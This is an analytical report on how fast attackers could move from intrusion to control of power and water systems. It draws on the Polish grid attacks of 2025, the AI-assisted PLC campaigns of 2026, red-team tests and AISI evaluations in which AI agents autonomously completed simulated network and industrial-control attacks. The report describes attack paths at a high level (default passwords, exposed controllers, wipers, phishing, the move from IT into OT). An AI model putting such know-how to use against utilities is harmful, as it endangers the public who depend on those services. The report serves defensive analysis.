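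The samples also contain few electricity companies. Mandiant's figures come from organisations that called it in, most often technology companies (17%) and financial ones (14.6%). A fifth of the SANS respondents work in energy, so only about 15 of the survey's detection times would come from that sector if energy companies had incidents as often as the others. Dragos says companies also misclassify some OT cases, often recording an IT incident when attackers compromise an ordinary Windows server that runs SCADA software.

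### From a second computer to a circuit breaker

An attack on grid control systems could cause physical damage before operators notice an intrusion, but the speed of data theft from IT networks is poor evidence for this. An attacker can copy files without understanding them, but to cut off a district they have to know which breakers supply it and how to command them. Commentators sometimes apply the fast IT figures directly to the grid anyway. Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing*, for example, argues that damage could come before detection because the security company Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest AI-assisted attacks get from initial access to stealing data in 25 minutes.

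A breakout can also end on another office computer that is no closer to the equipment than the first. In a well-separated network, the intruder still has to find a route into OT and get through it. Once inside OT, the attackers who caused the 2016 Kyiv blackout took just over two weeks to cause it, even though most of their malware was apparently already written.

The separation between office and OT networks at Littleton was so weak that an intruder with an administrator's password might have reached an OT machine about as quickly as a second office computer. That would have removed one delay, but the intruder would still have needed to know what the machine controlled and which commands would do harm. Volt Typhoon was collecting operating procedures and layout data there, which would have supplied part of that knowledge. According to Help Net Security's report on Dragos's findings for 2025,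 attackers are putting more effort into learning how physical processes work, which suggests that they now spend more time on this stage.

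## Poland in December 2025 and the controller attacks of 2026

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked two plants that produce both heat and electricity, but no customer lost power. In July 2026 attackers disrupted US water utilities through internet-connected controllers, and a cyberattack reportedly stopped a small British power station for four days. In some of these cases the attackers skipped the office network, where the attackers in Ukraine had spent months. In August 2026 US agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write tools for industrial controllers.

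### Thirty wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through its own substation, which usually has no staff on site. The regional distribution company monitors and controls it through a remote terminal unit (RTU). CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, found that the attackers got in through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of them.

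The attackers then damaged the devices they could access. They corrupted the software on RTUs, wiped computers that engineers use to view the substation, and in two cases disabled protective relays. They also reconfigured communication equipment so that engineers could not reach it. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms. Dragos, which took part in the response, said the attackers had disabled key equipment "beyond repair", according to The Hacker News (2026).

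At least part of this work seems to have been automated. The attackers damaged devices in the order of their network addresses, and when the attack failed on one device, it did not continue to the rest of its group. A simple script behaves like that, whereas a person watching the results or an autonomous attacker would probably have moved on to the next device.

CERT Polska says the day's attacks took place during the morning and afternoon, but doesn't say how long the destruction took at any single farm. The attackers had prepared part of the attack in advance. The corrupted software they loaded onto one type of RTU had a version number that none of the farms used, so they had probably obtained the original elsewhere. They seem to have compiled their wiper on 26 December, three days before the attack, although they could have forged that date.

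### Two heat and power plants

The larger of the two plants supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers tried to destroy the data on its internal network, but security software detected the file changes and halted the wiper on more than 100 machines where it was already running. They compiled a slightly modified version that afternoon and failed again. An AI system might have rewritten the wiper in minutes, but the speed would have helped only if the new version also got past the security software. The attackers did overwrite parts of the disks on at least one server. CERT Polska does not report that they controlled any of the plant's machinery, though they had been particularly interested in computers with "scada" in their names.

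The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, is the only Polish site where the attackers are known to have stopped machinery. The public learned of this only in August 2026, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Contractors were doing maintenance during the attack, and the plant's operators assumed that one of them had made a mistake. The operators reported the event for information only, but CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew of the other attacks.

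The attackers started from a wind farm they had already broken into. They crossed a private mobile network, which a distribution company uses to communicate with remote equipment, and reached a controller at the plant that still had its factory-set password. They tried to log in to the plant's main firewall but failed. They didn't need that access or a foothold in the plant's offices, because the controller could communicate with the plant's SCADA system and with the PLCs that ran its machinery.

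On 29 December the attackers returned to the plant's network at about 5:30. They stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password, and at about 7:00 the steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, which kept the outage short but erased the PLCs' logs. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

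The attackers also disabled ten pieces of network equipment, and CERT Polska is highly confident, based on the timing, that they used a script. Their attempt to connect to one manufacturer's motor drives failed, probably because they had not studied the drives well enough.

### How long the intruders had been inside

| | Wind and solar farms | Larger heat and power plant | Smaller heat and power plant |
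|---|---|---|---|
| Who was defending | Usually nobody on site | Security software on the computers | Plant staff |
| Earliest known trace | 8 December 2025 | March 2025, possibly of another group | 18 December 2025 |
| From that trace to the attack | 21 days | Nine to ten months | 11 days |
| Time to control | Unknown | No control of machinery reported | 11 days at most |
| Time to effect | No effect on generation | No effect on supply reported | About 90 minutes at most |
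| Recovery time | Not published | Not applicable | Short, but not published |

The date of the first break-in at the farms is unknown because the attackers reset the firewalls on the day of the attack, which erased most of the logs. On 8 December they changed the settings of a computer that displays a substation's state. On 25 December they explored the network and tried passwords at every farm that had a particular make of RTU.

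At the larger plant, intruders were active between March and July 2025 and again late in the year. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both periods of activity, but it thinks the pattern suggests a single patient group. In the first period the intruders worked mostly during business hours, perhaps to blend in with the staff or because those were their own working hours. Software could also have worked through the night, at some risk of being noticed.

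The pace of the attackers is clearest at the smaller plant. CERT Polska describes a week of reconnaissance, from 18 to 25 December. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports 11 days, apparently by counting up to the attack. The recorded activity falls on only a few of those days. For example, after failing to log in to the firewall, the attackers waited three days before trying again.

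An autonomous system could probably have done the same reconnaissance in far less than a week. But the last recorded step before the attack was on 25 December, and the attackers may have spent the next four days waiting for the date they had set to attack all the targets, much as the attackers in Ukraine may have done in October 2022.

Eleven days is also only slightly faster than the attack in Kyiv in 2016, when the attackers needed less than a week longer once they were in the control network. The attackers at the Polish plant saved time by skipping the months that attackers in Ukraine had spent in office networks, although it is unknown how long they needed to break into the wind farm.

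### Who did it, and with how much AI

How far these times apply to other attackers depends partly on how experienced these ones were. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, a group that overlaps with Sandworm and that Dragos also blames for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers matched those of a different Russian group, known for its interest in energy companies but not previously for destructive attacks. It could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part. The Record reports that the attack was formally attributed in July 2026 to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, whereas Sandworm belongs to military intelligence.

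Dragos links the attack on Poland to a team with ten years of practice attacking electricity grids. CERT Polska's evidence points to a different group, and if that group was responsible, it hit more than 30 sites in a day with no known record of such attacks.

CERT Polska reports only one trace of AI, at a manufacturing company that the attackers struck on the same day. A language model had probably written part of the wiper they used there, including comments that made no sense. The code overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but its method was slower than overwriting the whole file.

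### Why the power stayed on

The attackers ruined the remote terminal units (RTUs), which cut the distribution companies off from the wind farms. The farms kept running because turbines don't need an RTU to turn. CERT Polska thinks the attackers also had enough access to disrupt generation. Nobody knows whether they tried and failed, didn't know how, or only wanted to destroy equipment.

According to CERT Polska, the Polish system would have remained stable that day even without the output of all 30 farms. In Germany, suspected saboteurs near a substation knocked out five power station units with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts on 1 September 2026, but The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* reports that consumers kept their supply. That attack was physical, but a grid has to replace missing power in the same way whatever the cause.

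Polish politicians gave very different accounts of the danger. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system had never been at risk, according to Dragos, while The Record quotes a senior minister saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings fit Tusk's account better. The minister's figure matches the number of customers who get heat from the larger plant, where security software blocked most of the attackers' attempt to wipe computers. Losing those computers might have disrupted the plant in midwinter, but CERT Polska doesn't report that the attackers were about to cut anyone's electricity.

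### AI-written tools for industrial controllers

US agencies issued two advisories in 2026 about attacks on PLCs and similar devices. The first, AA26-097A, was published in April and updated in July. It warned of continuing attacks on internet-connected industrial devices made by three manufacturers, according to an expert in Global Security Mag's *Iranischer Cyberangriff auf britischen Energieerzeuger*. The Irish Times (2026) reports on an earlier campaign, in 2023, in which, according to the US, a group affiliated with Iran compromised at least 75 devices.

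AI is central to the second advisory, AA26-231A, which NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August as *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The five agencies report that attackers are looking for poorly protected controllers in the United States and using AI to write attack scripts, which they disguise as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts draw on public information and an existing software library for industrial automation. The attackers have used them to read data from controllers and write data to them. The agencies list energy among the six most targeted sectors, and NSA (2026) specifies both generation and distribution.

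The agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and testing tools to prepare for later disruption. They do not name the attackers, count the victims or confirm that any controller in this campaign stopped working. The advisory lists possible consequences, ranging from equipment damage to safety incidents.

The agencies also write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but they give no figures. They don't explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. They don't claim that AI chose the targets or ran the attacks, so by their description the attacks were AI-assisted rather than autonomous.

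Experts who spoke to Sabin (2026) for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* similarly said that AI shortens the time attackers need to understand specialised equipment but has not changed how they get in. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals to target it successfully. Attackers do most of this work before initial access, so AI could save them weeks of preparation without changing the measured time to control.

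### Water utilities and a British power station

The American water attacks came to light in Minnesota on 26 July 2026, and reports from other states followed. Summarising press coverage, The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* cites a count of more than 30 facilities in Minnesota and similar intrusions in at least 11 other states. Some places had flooding or lost water pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. Sabin describes the disruption as limited. CNBC reports that CISA, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency blamed Iran.

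Most or all of these attacks involved PLCs connected to the internet, but it is less certain that they involved AI. Mueller said in ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* that the group finds exposed controllers with AI-generated scripts, logs in with default passwords and disables them. In the August advisory, the agencies describe AI-written scripts for a type of controller that, according to Sabin, played a key role in the water attacks, but they do not say that those scripts caused the disruption.

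The British case is even less clear. On 22 August The Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had shut down a small power station for four days in July. The paper believed this was the first time hackers had stopped a British power plant. The government confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system had never been at risk. It has not formally blamed anyone. SecurityWeek notes that other papers' stories relied largely on The Telegraph's account, so they add little evidence.

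The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs for short periods when demand is high or the wind drops. A government source told The Telegraph that the plant was well below the size at which operators must report cyberattacks. That would explain why, according to The Irish Times, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power stations.

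Neither the government nor the centre has said how the attackers got in. According to ITPro, it is also not publicly known whether they reached the control systems or whether somebody disconnected the plant as a precaution while IT staff dealt with the intrusion. Mueller thinks that, if the press reports are correct, an exposed PLC was involved, and has medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American cases. The expert in Global Security Mag says too little is known even to speculate about whether the attackers used AI.

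It is therefore hard to match the four days to any of the clocks. They could be a recovery time, which would be far longer than the three to six hours that Ukrainian distributors needed in 2015. But many peaker plants run only a few hours a week, so the owner may have had little reason to hurry. The time to control is unknown.

### October to December 2026

In October 2026, attackers used internet-connected refrigeration controllers to overheat fridges and freezers in about 700 French supermarkets (The Business Times, *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*). Nobody has confirmed that AI played a role.

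The incidents reported at power companies in those months were milder. Topping (2026), in *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*, reports that an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at an electricity cooperative. A ransomware group claimed to have stolen data. In early December, pro-Russian hackers replaced the homepage of Kyiv's electricity distributor with propaganda. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*, attributes the power outages at the time to Russian strikes on energy infrastructure.

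On 27 November, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) relayed a Times of India story that a cyberattack had cut power in several Israeli cities. The story did not confirm the cause, so it isn't evidence of an attack.

More serious cases from these months may still emerge, since the British shutdown took about a month to become public and the attack on the smaller Polish plant took more than seven months. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that Britain would probably face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. The wording suggests that he did not count the July shutdown as such an attack.

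### Why exposed devices are a short route to control

When a PLC accepts connections from the internet, an attacker may be able to start on the machine that runs the equipment, without first searching an office network, stealing an employee's account or crossing from IT to OT. If the PLC also accepts a factory-set password, the attacker could take control within minutes. This is an estimate, because the published accounts of the water attacks and the British shutdown give no measured times.

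An attacker who has never seen a site can switch off its controller or lock out its owners, which may be enough to interrupt service at a pumping station or a small generator. Making the machinery damage itself, or timing a shutdown to do the most harm, requires knowledge of the process. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant spent a week exploring and in the end did little more than stop the controllers. Separate tests on industrial controllers measure how much of this learning an AI agent can do unaided.

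AI also adds little to the search for exposed devices, which attackers had already automated by 2012. But it could help an attacker who finds an unfamiliar device model and would otherwise have to skip it.

Attackers can take the short route only where someone has left a device exposed to the internet. The expert in Global Security Mag thinks the attackers picked their victims from the results of a search engine for connected devices and had no strategic plan. Attackers who will accept any exposed target can be very fast, but those who need a particular utility may find nothing exposed there and have to go through its office network, as the attackers in Ukraine did.

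### Many small sites and one control centre

Small energy sites suit attackers who want to repeat the same attack many times. According to Dragos, the sites are numerous and built on tight budgets, their owners need remote access to maintain them, and many are too small for the security rules that apply to large power stations. They are also often set up alike, so an attacker who has worked out how to damage one site can use the same method on the next.

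But an attacker who breaks into one of these sites controls only that site. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers who controlled three distributors' systems cut off about 225,000 customers through some 50 substations. In Poland, the attackers got into at least 30 substations, but no customers lost power. The type of equipment explains much of the difference. Disconnecting a distribution substation cuts power to the customers it feeds, however much is available elsewhere, whereas other power stations make up the loss when a wind farm stops.

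A small site may also be a poor starting point for reaching the control centre. Polish distribution companies generally require a simple serial connection between their SCADA systems and the farms, which carries readings and commands but is much harder to use to break into the company's network. That protection has limits, since the attackers reached the smaller heat and power plant indirectly, through the mobile network. CERT Polska doesn't report that the attackers reached the distribution company's own control systems.

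To cause an outage through small sites, attackers would have to command many of them at once. Dragos thinks the access gained in Poland could have caused an outage if the attackers had known the individual sites better or reached many more at the same time, though how many more would depend on the grid. Working at machine speed could help attackers do both. In Poland, the attackers' script gave up on a group of devices after one failure, and they left some computers intact because the password wasn't the one they expected. An autonomous attacker could have looked for another way into each of those devices and computers, at every farm in parallel.

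## What red-team tests and grid exercises have shown

Investigators in Ukraine and Poland had to reconstruct the attackers' timetables from incomplete logs. Red teams record their actions as they work, so their tests should give more accurate times. One consultant said his team had broken into a power company in a day, another team needed three days, and a US government team took over military computers in four. None of these times includes operating grid equipment. Two much better documented tests each ran for about three months and ended before the testers could command any equipment.

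### A power company in a day

On 8 April 2008, the security consultant Ira Winkler told a conference in San Francisco how his team had tested a power company's security. According to *Experts Hack Power Grid in Less Than a Day* (bednarz, 2008), a post on the technology site Slashdot, the team spent a day setting up its tools and another attacking. By the end, it controlled several of the company's computers, which gave it "the ability to hack into the control network".

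The testers started with no access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers Break Into Power Station, In Less Than A Day*, they searched online groups for people interested in SCADA software and emailed them about a benefits cut, with a link that installed spyware. The company had approved the test, but the employees who clicked presumably had no warning. It is unclear whether the security staff knew about the test.

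Winkler's timing therefore covers only the compromise of a few desktop computers. He believed the control network was within reach, and he may have been right, but the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 probably took months to get from compromising their first office computer to opening a circuit breaker.

Other reports credited the team with more than that. *Power Down* (Desmond, 2008) reported that the team could access the network controlling the station's monitoring and distribution from the employees' computers. BetaNews' *White hat hackers infiltrate a power grid in one day* reported that the team was inside the SCADA networks "in a matter of hours". Two days after the talk, GlobalSpec's *Security experts take over power grid in minutes* (2008) shortened the time again in its headline, but its text still gave a day of preparation and about a day of access.

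The one-day figure rests on Winkler's recollection of a test for a client he did not name, and no public test report is available to check it. He also made his living from such tests, so he had a reason to make the break-in sound easy. A day is still a believable time for getting into an office network. *Breaking into power station in three* (2008) reports that Winkler had used the same trick in several approved tests, and the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 probably got in through malicious emails too.

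### Three days on foot

In 2016 an electricity cooperative in the American Midwest hired RedTeam Security, a Minnesota firm, to test its defences while a crew from the news site Tech Insider filmed. After some reconnaissance, the testers set out to break into several buildings in three days, according to Federal Times' *Hacking group infiltrates utility to demonstrate cyber vulnerabilities* (2017). They used copied ID cards and gaps in alarm coverage to reach laptops, tablets and server rooms, where they collected administrators' credentials. The job covered eight locations, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Crack Businesses’ Security Using Social Engineering*.

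One attempt failed when the testers could not talk their way past the lobby of a dispatch centre. SDN Communications, a telecoms company, may be describing the same attempt when it reports that a suspicious supervisor turned away testers who said they had come to check the internet speed.

The journalists followed the team for three days, according to Business Insider's *Inside the world of 'white hat' hackers*, so the three-day figure may reflect the filming schedule as much as the difficulty of the job. Federal Times calls the company fully compromised. How close the stolen credentials brought the testers to the breakers would depend on how well the cooperative had separated its office network from its operational technology (OT).

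An attacker who can walk into a server room avoids some of the barriers that slow a remote intruder. An AI system might have helped plan the visits, but it could not have shortened the three days by much, because people still had to climb the fences and talk to the receptionist.

### The 1997 attack on the grid took place on paper

An older and larger claim is about Eligible Receiver, a US military exercise in June 1997. *The CIA Blames Hackers for Power Outages* (2008), a post on a Columbia University website, repeats a common version of the claim, that simulated hackers "showed that they could shut down the US power grid".

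In the exercise Eligible Receiver 97, a red team led by the NSA broke into military computers, but the attack on the grid was simulated. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, which is based on interviews with two former NSA officials, describes the attack on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities as a tabletop game. The game was meant to supply events for the real intrusion into US Pacific Command's computers. The declassified papers that Martelle (2018) published with commentary in *Eligible Receiver 97* support this. One of them lists "over a dozen" cyberattacks on civilian power systems alongside hostage-taking at satellite stations, and Martelle describes these events as fictional.

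Martelle also writes that the team showed it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks. The most detailed briefing slides are heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell what the demonstration involved. The former head of the red team was still campaigning for full declassification more than 20 years later.

The four days therefore apply to an attack on military networks, which involved no grid equipment. The team used freely available software and gained the highest level of access on more than 35 government networks. SC Magazine, citing a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that the team got into the National Military Command Center on the first day, and that many of the systems had very simple passwords or none. The testers worked under legal restrictions, which an NSA lawyer had to explain to the Attorney General beforehand. One tester later said that they had used only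 about 30% of what they had prepared.

### Three months with a federal red team

CISA tests US critical infrastructure operators at their request and publishes detailed accounts of the tests without naming the operators. A few people at each organisation, known as trusted agents, know about the test and stay in contact with the testers.

CISA (2023) describes a three-month test in 2022 of a large organisation with sites across the United States. The testers emailed seven employees and built rapport with some of them until they accepted an online meeting. Two of the seven ran the testers' software. The testers then took over a domain controller, the server that manages logins for the organisation's Windows computers, and spread to several sites.

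The testers reached neither of the two sensitive business systems that the trusted agents had asked them to reach. Multifactor authentication kept them out of one, and they ran out of time to carry out their plan for the other. The organisation never noticed them during the three months, even when they tried to provoke a response.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a later test that provides more useful timings and came closer to industrial equipment. The test covered about three months at another unnamed organisation. The testers first emailed 13 employees, but a security control blocked their software. They then found and used a backdoor on a web server, probably left over from an earlier security test.

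Within a week of getting in, the red team had moved to several servers and secured lasting access to four. After about two weeks it had taken over a domain controller, which gave it access to nearly every Windows computer in the organisation.

Progress then slowed, and the testers never found a way into the network with the OT devices, which was on the list of targets the trusted agents had given them. They infected administrators' workstations and waited several weeks for someone to connect one to a more sensitive network, but as far as they could tell nobody did. They got into a database that collected readings from OT devices, where they could have falsified information that the organisation used to make decisions. Late in the test they found a password for a screen showing system status and alarms. They opened the screen, but had little time left and did nothing further with it.

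The alert announcing the report (CISA, 2024) makes the finding sound stronger by mentioning a path to "compromise" the operator interface. According to the full report, the testers could open the interface but had found no way to compromise the equipment behind it. An attacker in that position has some view of the process but has not shown any control over it.

If skilled people can take over most of an office network in two weeks, as this test suggests, the attackers who struck Ukraine in 2015 probably did not need all their months in the distributors' office networks to do the same. One test is weak evidence, though, and the organisation's management had made this one easier by accepting the risk of outdated software on the web server, which its security staff had warned about.

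### Twenty minutes at a water utility

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two tests it had run at the same time, one at a government services organisation and the other at a water utility. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers used similar methods at both organisations and took over both Windows networks.

The government services organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it. Its security staff were receiving thousands of false alarms. They looked at some alerts the testers had triggered, but could not work out who owned the system concerned and marked the alerts as false. The testers read the staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

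At the water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links. Security staff cut off the three computers after about ten, two and twenty minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The testers had lost access, so the utility's IT staff ran the testers' software on a designated computer, and the test continued from there.

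A summary by WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing threat information, attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting staff act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget (*CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026).

Twenty minutes is shorter than criminals' average breakout time in 2025, but far longer than their fastest. The testers still used one of the computers to copy a directory of the utility's users, computers and access rights before the defenders cut that computer off, according to Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes*. An autonomous attacker could have read the directory and acted on it within the same few minutes, while a human team would need longer to study it.

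The testers later used a password meant for another service to reach the intermediate machine through which staff enter the utility's OT network. The machine could not connect to the internet, so the testers' software could not connect back to them, and the attempt raised an alert that led security staff to isolate the machine. WaterISAC writes that the utility blocked an attempt to reach its control network. Trout, which sells access controls for such networks, stresses that the testers had already logged in, and quotes CISA as saying that they "had visibility over the OT network". The two accounts are compatible because the testers logged in before staff isolated the machine.

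Software that needs no instructions from outside would depend less on that connection. But a capable AI model usually runs on large computers elsewhere, so an AI attacker might have lost contact in the same way.

### How the rules change the times

| Test | Starting access | What the defenders knew | Time | Furthest point | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military exercise, 1997 | Unknown | Unclear | Four days | Military computers; the grid attack was fictional | Redacted papers and participants' memories |
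| Power company, described in 2008 | None | Unclear | One day, after a day of set-up | Several company computers | One tester's talk |
| Midwestern cooperative, 2016 | None | The cooperative had hired the testers | Three days, after reconnaissance | Server rooms and administrators' credentials | Film and press reports |
| Infrastructure organisation, 2022 | None | A few insiders knew | Three months | Workstations connected to the target systems | Official report |
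| Infrastructure organisation, published 2024 | None | A few insiders knew; security staff learned of the web server's flaw during the test | Two weeks to a domain controller, about three months in all | A status and alarm screen | Official report |
| Water utility, published 2026 | None, then a computer supplied by the utility | A few insiders knew | First access lost within 20 minutes | The entry machine for the OT network | Official report, known here through summaries |

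Some rules slow testers down. In the test published in 2024, the testers reported the flaw in the web server straight away because they considered it so dangerous. The organisation's security staff then searched for intruders and, over several weeks, removed the testers from all but four machines. The testers had to spend time rebuilding their access. A real attacker would not have reported the flaw and might have stayed unnoticed for longer.

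Other rules speed testers up. In the same test, the trusted agents and the testers eventually agreed that the security staff would stop blocking the testers and only report what they saw. The trusted agents also told the testers which parts of the network held the most important systems, information an attacker would have had to find. At the water utility, a real intruder would have needed another way in after losing the first three computers, and nobody measured how long that would have taken.

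The choice of organisations may also distort the results. An organisation that asks for a test probably takes security more seriously than most, though it may ask because it suspects something is wrong. CISA has tested at least one organisation, a federal agency, without notice. That test, in early 2023, began with a long simulated attack. This gave a more realistic measure of how long intruders could stay, but the agency had no grid to control.

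Testers also measure how defenders react when an attack becomes obvious. At the end of the test published in 2024, the testers set off 13 events that should have attracted attention. When they ran imitation ransomware on several workstations, two of the nine affected users reported it, and five others probably just restarted their computers. Somebody had also switched off the alert for new administrator accounts. Each of these lapses would have given an attacker more time.

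### Why testers stop before the switch

A red team at a working utility rarely has permission to open a breaker, because doing so could cut off customers and a wrong command could damage equipment that takes months to replace. The utility wants to know whether an intruder could reach the controls, and a screenshot showing that the team had access to them is usually enough.

As a result, the tests don't measure time to effect. They also leave doubt about when time to control ends, because the only sure way to find out whether equipment will carry out a command is to send one. Testers who stop once they reach an operator's screen don't know whether a command would have gone through or whether a protective relay or an alert operator would have intervened.

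The US government once sent harmful commands to a large machine on purpose, in a staged attack. In 2007 the press obtained a video of the attack, produced for the Homeland Security Department, in which simulated hackers make the machine shake until it breaks apart and smokes. *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct* (Schneier, 2007) quotes the original report, which describes the machine as a turbine, but according to Data Center Knowledge it was a diesel generator.

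The demonstration showed that commands alone can destroy heavy equipment. It did not measure how long a break-in would take, because the people running it had arranged access to the machine. A manager at NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, called the video an unrealistic picture of how the power system would operate, according to Electricity Forum's *Video Shows Hacker Hit on Power Grid*. Other experts in the same article said that intruders would need specialised knowledge, including how to turn off warning systems. Winkler thought the grid was easy to break into but did not believe that anyone could scale the method up to threaten the whole grid.

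### A decoy power company

Decoy networks let defenders time real intruders without risking a real utility. In the summer of 2018, the security company Cybereason put one online that resembled an electricity company's network, with an office side and a control side. Within two days, an intruder had got in and prepared the access for sale on a criminal market. Some days later, another intruder, apparently the buyer, logged in and began looking for a way from the office machines to the control systems.

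The two days are the time to initial access, which none of the five clocks includes. That time depends mostly on how often criminals scan the internet and how easy the decoy is to enter, and Cybereason had made it easy to attract intruders. The first intruder probably spent the days before the second arrived finding a buyer. Arranging the hand-off in advance would have shortened that wait, but faster hacking would not have.

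Someone who bought access to the office computers of a decoy electricity company went looking for the control systems instead of stealing files or demanding a ransom. But a decoy can't show whether the buyer could have caused a blackout, because it has no customers and its equipment controls nothing.

### Exercises with a written timetable

The largest grid exercise in North America is GridEx, which NERC has held every two years since 2011. NERC's *GridEx III Report* (2016) describes the November 2015 exercise, in which the industry practised its response to simulated cyber and physical attacks. NERC reports that 6,500 people from 450 organisations took part in the November 2017 exercise. Staff responded to the simulated attacks over two days, and executives discussed the crisis in a separate tabletop session on the second day.

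The planners of an exercise like this decide beforehand what the attackers achieve and when, and tell the players at the chosen time, so nobody breaks into a utility. *Hacking the Lights Out*, a magazine article by a participant in a similar exercise, describes a scenario in which attackers break into several transmission substations and knock out equipment. The players had to deal with the consequences, but no one had to find a way into a substation, so the exercise could not measure how long that takes.

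The planners of a grid exercise decide when the simulated attack succeeds, based on how much they want to fit into the schedule. In a two-day exercise, for example, they might plan a blackout for the first afternoon. A scenario in which an AI system takes over dozens of substations in an hour would be no better as evidence of how quickly a real attack could happen, because the planners would have chosen that timing too.

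Exercises can still measure how defenders respond, because the defenders make their own decisions. In Eligible Receiver, the Americans had trouble deciding whether an intrusion was a crime or an attack, and therefore whether the police or the military should respond. The government services organisation in CISA's 2026 tests had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because its security staff had no written procedure for passing on a suspicion and tended to wait. Such delays would matter more against a faster attacker, and an exercise can expose them without anyone touching a live network.

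Recovery is easier to test realistically, because engineers can practise on equipment that serves no customers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its RADICS programme, which developed tools for restarting a grid after a cyberattack, with the aim of restoring power within a week. DARPA held trials with real substation equipment on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. It ran one of them jointly with the Energy Department's Liberty Eclipse exercise in November 2018.

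In that trial's scenario, the power had already been out for weeks, and engineers had to restart the grid from nothing while a red team interfered with their work. The time the attackers needed to cause the blackout was again an assumption. But the trial tested recovery under continued attack, which Ukraine's engineers largely did not face in 2015 and 2016, when the attackers did not cut the power again after crews restored it. An intruder who still has access while crews are reconnecting substations may attack every system they bring back, and recovery could then take much longer than it did in Ukraine.

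## AI agents in simulated company and industrial networks

Researchers use simulated networks to test how far AI systems can get without human help. An attacker in a simulated network can go all the way to the equipment, which a red team at a working utility cannot do. In May 2026 an AI model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. In tests on simulated company networks, running times ranged from 12 minutes where the flaws were already known to a median of 43 hours for one model on a well-protected network. None of these networks had a security team trying to remove the attacker.

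### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. AISI gives an AI agent a goal and lets it work without human direction. The agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next.

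The first range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it has about 20 machines in four subnetworks and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones so testers can score partial progress.

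Cooling Tower is closer to a grid than The Last Ones is. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It has far fewer steps than The Last Ones but went unsolved for longer, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. Cooling Tower also contains ordinary IT systems that an agent has to deal with.

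In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, so the tests don't cover breaking in. AISI limits how much text the agent can process, usually to 100 million tokens per attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and an agent uses so many because it rereads much of its earlier work at each step. An attempt that reached this limit cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 model.

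### From failure to three completions in ten

AISI had already tested seven models on the two ranges, according to an index of its work, but no model completed either range until April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this newer Anthropic model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

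Mythos Preview failed on the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the IT section, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking operational technology (OT).

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as the second model to complete one of the ranges.

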